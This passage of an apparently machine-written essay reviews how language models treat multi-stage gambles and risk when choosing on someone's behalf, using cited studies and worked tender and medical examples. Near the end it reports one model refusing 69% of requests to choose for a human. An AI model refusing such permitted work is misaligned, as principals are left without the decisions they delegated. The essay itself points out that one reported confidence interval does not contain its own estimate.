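Horton and colleagues think their results tentatively support Oprea's view, but they don't think simulations can settle the dispute. The instruction about maths ability is a problem because a strong model playing someone who is bad at maths still has its own skills. Its errors therefore look more like an imitation of such a person's answers than real difficulty with a calculation.

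A comparison in Zheng's appendix avoids this problem because it varies how models reason instead of whom they play. GPT-4o showed the human pattern for both lotteries and mirrors. The pattern was weaker when GPT-4o wrote out its reasoning first, and it largely vanished in o1, an early reasoning model. Complexity is therefore a good explanation for much of the apparent attitude to risk, at least in GPT-4o.

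If the same applies to two-stage gambles, a compound-risk premium could appear in a model that has no particular aversion to extra stages. A two-stage mirror would test this. The food importer's bid, with its 60% chance of reaching the shortlist and 45% chance of then winning $52,000, becomes a certain payment of 45% of 60% of $52,000, or $14,040. A model that undervalues this payment as much as the bid has trouble with the calculation, while one that undervalues only the bid has trouble with how it treats chance.

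### Do models distort stated probabilities?

If a model's choices show probability weighting that no utility function can explain, they violate the independence axiom and therefore violate reduction or compound independence.

*Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reported that models distorted probabilities more than people did. It tested GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. Each model saw ten red or blue boxes, one of which hid a coin, and bet part of its points on the colour of the box with the coin. The fitted parameters implied that all five models treated likely events as more likely than they were, and unlikely events as less likely.

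This is hard to reconcile with how two of the models bet. With six red boxes and four blue ones, a bet on red gains 20% of the stake on average, so an expected-value maximiser should bet as much as possible. o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 bet around 90% of their points whatever the ratio, and earned the highest scores. The fitted distortion may partly reflect how reliably they picked the more likely colour.

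GPT-4o's results also differ between studies. It appeared to exaggerate high probabilities in Li and colleagues' task, but it undervalued likely gains in Zheng's lotteries and mostly gave the expected value in Horton and colleagues' experiment. So GPT-4o doesn't seem to have one fixed way of weighting probabilities that we could apply to a two-stage gamble.

For reasoning models, the estimates can be even less informative. Ge and colleagues' fit for GPT-5.1 gives a weighting parameter of 0.81, where 1 means no distortion, and a slightly curved utility function. An agent with these values would pick the option with the higher expected value in all three pairs of gains, but so would an agent that takes both money and probabilities at face value, so the choices can't distinguish the two. The published confidence interval for the weighting parameter, 1.14 to 1.22, also doesn't contain the estimate.

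The two agents would treat a compound lottery differently, though. Offered a 50% chance of a ticket with a 50% chance of paying 100, the agent with GPT-5.1's fitted values would price the reduced form at 23.5, but it would work backward through the compound form and price it at 18.9. The other agent would price both forms at 25.

Mikaelson and colleagues' results leave a similar gap, because all their gambles had even odds. A model could treat 50% as 50% but 25% as 33%, and it would look risk-neutral in their tests. It would price the same two-stage gamble at 25 if it worked backward from the second stage, but it would price the reduced form at 33.

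### Which explanation fits which model

Calculation best explains how recent reasoning models such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6 choose when the stakes are modest and the question states the odds. These models should have compound-risk premiums close to zero, though habit or imitation may still determine what they choose when two options are tied.

Older and conversational models, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, are more likely to respond to wording or copy human answers, so they may choose either the compound lottery or its reduced form over the other, depending on the prompt. Claude Opus 5 doesn't fit this division well. It is recent and capable, but its choices depend more on presentation and it becomes more cautious as the stakes rise, so its treatment of two-stage gambles is hard to predict.

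Changing where the word "guaranteed" appears would help distinguish between the explanations. The table is based on the assumptions that people would react to a "100% chance" as they do to a "guaranteed" prize, and that no other habit affects the model's choices.

| Question | Calculates expected value | Repeats human answers | Follows "guaranteed" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% chance to go on, then a guaranteed 3,000 or an 80% chance of 4,000 | Riskier | Safer | Safer |
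| The same, but with a "100% chance" of 3,000 | Riskier | Safer | No preference |
| 25% chance of 3,000 or 20% chance of 4,000 | Riskier | Riskier, weakly | No preference |
| Guaranteed entry to a draw with a 25% chance of 3,000, or a 20% chance of 4,000 | Riskier | Riskier, weakly | Safer |

The last row is the most useful for identifying a reaction to the word itself, because the guaranteed entry changes nothing about the odds.

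These questions can't distinguish a model that repeats human answers from one that distorts probabilities and works backward, because both would choose differently in the two-stage game and its reduced form. Prices could distinguish them, because if a model works backward, as the Prelec agent does, its prices for simple lotteries determine its price for a two-stage gamble. A model that repeats human answers need not give that price.

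## What violations mean when a model chooses on someone's behalf

When a model chooses for someone else, the principal bears the consequences of any mistakes the model makes about gambles with several stages. Such gambles are common in delegated work. A firm may prepare a bid without knowing whether the client will open the tender, and a buyer may act on a forecast that is only sometimes reliable.

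Medical tests have the same structure when the result decides the treatment. Suppose 30% of patients test positive and get a drug that works for 80% of them, while the rest get a second drug that works for 60%. The overall success rate is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 66%. A third drug, given to everyone without testing, works for 64%. An agent that marks down staged options by 10% would score the test at 59.4% and skip it, so two fewer patients per 100 would recover.

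### The cost of misjudging a tender

Suppose a building firm has time to prepare only one bid and asks a model to choose it. A school contract offers a 40% chance of earning 10,000. A bridge contract has a 50% chance of opening for bids, and if it opens, the firm has an 84% chance of earning the same 10,000. The school bid is worth 4,000 on average and the bridge bid 4,200. An agent that values staged gambles at 10% below their average payoff values the bridge bid at 3,780, so it picks the school bid, and the firm earns 200 less per decision on average.

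Ordinary risk aversion can't justify this choice. The prize is the same in both cases, and a 42% chance of it is better than a 40% chance for anyone who wants the money and doesn't mind how many draws it takes.

The firm would also struggle to detect the error from its results. If one agent chose the school 100 times and another chose the bridge 100 times, the agent choosing the bridge would win more contracts only about 59% of the time.

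An agent can also make the opposite mistake and ignore the first stage. It then overvalues the bridge bid at 8,400 but still makes the right choice. If the chance that the tender opens falls to 30%, the bridge bid is worth 2,520, but the agent still picks it, which costs the firm 1,480 per decision.

Ignoring a stage is usually the more expensive mistake. Suppose the bridge bid is worth 4,200 and the alternative is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 8,400.

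| Agent | Chooses wrongly when the alternative is worth | Share of decisions | Average loss over all decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks the staged bid down by 10% | 3,780 to 4,200 | 5% | 10.50 |
| Ignores the first stage | 4,200 to 8,400 | 50% | 1,050 |

A small penalty for each extra stage changes an agent's choice only when the options are close in value. But the penalties can add up in a long process. An agent that discounts an option by 10% for each extra stage undervalues one with four extra stages by 34%.

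An agent that ignores a stage both options share can still rank them correctly by average payoff, because the stage reduces both values by the same factor. But it overestimates both payoffs, which does harm if it also has to decide whether bidding is worthwhile. If the bridge bid costs 5,000 to prepare before anyone knows whether the tender will open, it loses 800 on average, while an agent that ignores the first stage expects to gain 3,400.

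### When several calls share one decision

A system can also mishandle stages even when none of its components is biased against them. Developers often split a task among several calls to the same model, and each call may receive only part of the problem. Suppose the firm instructs the system to pursue the larger contract unless doing so lowers the chance of winning by more than 15 percentage points. A tender has a 50% chance of opening. If it opens, the firm can submit a standard bid, with a 90% chance of earning 10,000, or an ambitious bid, with a 70% chance of earning 14,000.

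1. The planning call compares whole paths, which give a 45% chance of 10,000 or a 35% chance of 14,000. The difference is 10 points, so it plans the ambitious bid, and the firm spends 300 on drawings that only this bid needs.
2. The tender opens.
3. The bidding call sees only the last stage, where the chances are 90% and 70%. The difference is now 20 points, so it submits the standard bid.

The firm has wasted 300 on drawings, and its bid is worth 9,000 on average instead of 9,800.

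From the outside, this looks like the human pattern in Kahneman and Tversky's two-stage game. The system would choose the ambitious bid from the reduced forms but ends up with the standard bid in the two-stage gamble. Yet both calls applied the same rule correctly. The plan failed because the rule depends on differences in probability, and the bidding call applied it without accounting for the first stage, which had halved those differences in the planner's comparison. Maximising average payoff would have avoided the problem, since the ambitious bid has the higher average both from the start (4,900 against 4,500) and after the tender opens (9,800 against 9,000).

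Developers can distinguish a fault in the system from a preference of the model by rerunning the split task with the original plan and the odds of the whole path included in the bidding call. If the model now keeps to the plan, the missing information caused the earlier switch. If it still switches, it may be giving extra weight to the current stage.

The agent might also lose track of the plan. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) notes that agents can be coherent on single-turn tasks and still drift from their commitments over longer ones. Its benchmark has agents from eight model families decide whether to claim a reward or defer it over 20 steps. This tests patience and persistence, so it doesn't show how often agents abandon a plan between the two stages of a lottery.

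### Whose attitude should the delegate follow?

The building firm wanted the highest average profit, but other principals may dislike gambles with several stages or unknown odds. Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024), in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, discuss three views of how to take risks for another person, which they draw from the philosopher Johanna Thoma:

- **Permissive:** the delegate may use any reasonable attitude to risk, including its own.
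- **Required:** some outside standard fixes the attitude, whatever the principal or the delegate thinks.
- **Deferential:** the delegate should adopt the principal's attitude as far as possible.

Clatterbuck and colleagues think deference to the user is most plausible when an AI represents them, for example by arranging meetings in their name. It's less clear what attitude to risk an AI should have when it is only a tool for getting a good result. This philosophical argument is about risk in general, but it also applies to how an AI treats multi-stage lotteries.

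The case for a delegate that always reduces compound lotteries is strongest when the principal wants only the result. Delegation removes some of the best reasons for disliking stages. A person who hands over the bidding and hears only whether the firm won doesn't spend a nervous month waiting for the decision, so for that person the tender is effectively a one-stage gamble. A delegate that reduces can still be as cautious as the principal wants.

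The case for following the principal's preferences is that the choice belongs to the principal. Clatterbuck and colleagues imagine a cautious client whose financial adviser secretly makes a very risky bet with the client's savings and wins. The client has lost nothing if their caution was only a means to having more money, but has lost something despite the profit if they also cared about not running such risks. Someone who cares in this way about avoiding staged gambles could likewise object to a delegate that chose the bridge.

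*Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (2025), a study of AI agents that would speak for patients, notes that medical proxies are officially supposed to be faithful to the patient's wishes, but that human proxies often reinterpret or override those wishes under stress. A model that replaced a patient's aversion to a staged treatment with its own calculation would also override that patient's wishes.

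Clatterbuck and colleagues point out that a mismatch between a model's attitudes and its user's might even be preferable if the user's attitudes rest on errors in reasoning. Aversion to compound lotteries could be such an error. Aydogan and colleagues found that actuaries were far less averse than students to compound lotteries with known odds, but just as averse to unknown odds. Training may therefore remove much of the aversion to compound lotteries but little of the aversion to unknown odds.

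A sensible default would therefore be to reduce whenever the odds are stated, and to follow the principal's attitude when they aren't. The principal should be able to override this default after seeing the reduced probabilities. Someone who avoided the bridge because a 50% chance of it opening sounded bad may change their mind after learning that the choice is between 42% and 40%. Someone who needs an answer by March has a good reason to avoid a slow tender, and the reduced form leaves that reason out. If a principal understands the odds and still dislikes the stages, the delegate should probably defer when the money is the principal's own. The case for deferring is weaker when the principal is a manager spending a company's money.

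The philosopher Lara Buchak argues that a delegate who knows nothing about the principal's attitude to risk should use the most risk-averse attitude that is reasonable. Applying the same rule to aversion to multi-stage lotteries would be a mistake in the tender example, because it would justify taking a 40% chance over a 42% chance of the same prize.

### How models choose for a person

Some current models become more cautious when they choose for a human. Mikaelson and colleagues offered nine models an even-odds gamble worth 10 tokens on average and asked them to choose for themselves, for a human or for another AI. In the human case, the models had to estimate the person's preferences. Five of the nine had a clearly lower certainty equivalent when choosing for a human than when choosing for themselves.

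| Model | For itself | For a human |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 9.60 | 7.76 |
| GLM-5.2 | 9.50 | 8.34 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.10 | 7.98 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.44 | 9.58 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9.50 | 9.10 |

GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3-8B made no meaningful distinction, so they may need explicit instructions from a principal who wants caution. The models in the table may choose too cautiously for a principal who doesn't want it. All these gambles had one stage, so we don't know whether any of the models would also choose as if people dislike multi-stage gambles.

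A model choosing for someone can also refuse to choose. Claude Opus 5.5 refused 69% of the calls that asked it to choose for a human when the tokens had no monetary value.

Buchanan and Foster argue that a principal can't specify preferences in advance for every decision a model might face, so the model's own attitude determines the remaining choices. If many people use the same model, they share its mistakes. One contractor that avoids uncertain tenders loses a little money, but if most contractors relied on a model with the same bias, clients with uncertain tenders might get few bids. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) warns more generally that widespread delegation could make people's behaviour more uniform. Both arguments concern possible effects, which nobody seems to have measured for staged gambles.

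### What people expect from a delegate

People tend to assume that a model will choose as they would. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, He, Shorrer and Xia (2025) had 300 people make choices and then predict what GPT-4o would choose for a human user.

| Wager | People staked | GPT-4o staked | People's prediction for GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% chance of tripling the stake, up to 100 tokens | 32 | 12 | 36 |
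| 50% chance of 2.5 times the stake, up to 200 tokens | 92 | 123 | 97 |

GPT-4o was more cautious than people on one wager and bolder on the other, and people didn't expect either difference. For every ten extra tokens people staked themselves, they expected GPT-4o to stake about four more. More experience with AI didn't noticeably reduce this tendency.

He and colleagues use a mathematical model to show that such beliefs lead people to delegate too much. In the same model, making an AI's choices somewhat closer to people's can leave some users worse off, because they respond by delegating decisions they should have made themselves. The experiment measured predictions about one older AI model, and its participants didn't delegate anything.

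In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) asked 147 people in the United States to choose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, then write instructions for an AI that would choose for them. The participants later answered 13 new questions, and Claude Opus 4.5 answered the same ones on their behalf. Claude matched 75% of the answers when it had a person's earlier choices and 71% when it had the written instructions.

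The gap between instructions and past choices was larger for people who violated expected utility theory in ways like the Allais pattern. For people without such violations, instructions worked about as well as past choices. These violations also imply a failure of reduction or compound independence, so the people whose treatment of stages is hardest to predict may also be the worst at describing what they want.

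When people were asked whether to give the AI their instructions or their past choices, 35% picked the one that led to fewer matches. Giving Claude both didn't solve the problem, because when the two pointed to different lotteries, Claude followed the written instructions 66% of the time, although they were less accurate.

The delegated lotteries all had one stage. Ellis and Huang separately asked people to invest in a single coin flip and in a two-stage version with the same odds, but they used the answers only as background measures. Segal's result implies that a delegate that sees only one-stage choices can't learn how its principal feels about a lottery being split into stages.

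### Remedies

No known experiment has tested a remedy for failed reduction in a model that chooses for someone else. The available evidence comes from one-stage gambles, and applying it to compound lotteries relies on argument.

Ordinary software can reduce a compound lottery by multiplying its probabilities, so arithmetic need not be an obstacle. But a model that has the right figure may still not base its choice on it. Mikaelson and colleagues examined 13,538 answers in which older and newer models turned down the option with the higher expected value. All but three of the models stated an expected value in at least 93% of these answers, and the figure was rarely wrong. Their written reasoning suggests that they usually did the calculation and then chose on other grounds.

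A stricter version would show the model only the reduced form, so that its choice could not depend on the stages. But the stages sometimes contain useful information. If the building firm can wait until the bridge tender opens before spending 5,000 on its bid, the opportunity is worth 0.5 × (8,400 − 5,000) = 1,700 on average. If it must pay first, it loses 800 on average. Describing the tender as a 42% chance of 10,000 at a cost of 5,000 would hide this difference. The software therefore needs to know what the firm will do at each stage before it calculates the reduced form, and it should keep any dates and costs that matter.

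A system could give the model the same decision in two separate sessions, once with the stages and once in reduced form. If the model chooses differently, the system can flag the decision for a person to check. It should repeat each version with the options in both orders. This method catches only violations that change the choice, but those are the ones that cost the principal money.

Ellis and Huang's results suggest asking the principal for example choices as well as written instructions. Some examples should pair a staged gamble with its reduced form and add a small bonus to one of them, so that the choice isn't just a tie-break. A model could also draft the instructions itself. When Claude wrote a description of each person's preferences from their earlier choices, it matched 74% of the new answers, but GPT-5.4 did no better with its own descriptions than with people's instructions.

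Asking the user about every decision would defeat the purpose of delegating, so a system might ask only when the compound and single-stage descriptions lead to different choices. The question should show both the odds of each stage and the overall odds. *Delegating or Doing?* (2026) describes an earlier study in which people let AI agents handle everyday tasks such as booking flights and could inspect the agent's plan. Their trust fell easily when a plan only looked plausible. People can check a plan more easily when it includes the numbers.

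The firm could fix a decision rule by telling the model to combine the odds of all stages and choose the bid with the highest average profit. Some evidence suggests that models respond to instructions about risk. In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026), eight written personas changed how much risk Llama-3.3-70B took in a foraging game, and the risk levels followed the intended order. But getting the order right doesn't mean that a model will adopt the exact attitude a principal wants. Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025) studied 50 models and found that training them to be harmless, helpful and honest made them more risk-averse, and that this caution persisted despite prompts to change it. Bini and colleagues also found that an instruction to use expected utility had only a modest effect.

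How well a rule works may depend on the situation. In some of Mikaelson and colleagues' scenarios, such as one about agricultural policy, adding a sentence telling the model to maximise a particular quantity changed its choices considerably. In the scenarios that stated a bad consequence, such as a bridge closing, the wording hardly mattered. A firm that relies on a written rule should test it on decisions with serious consequences, because a model that follows the rule for routine tenders may ignore it in those cases.
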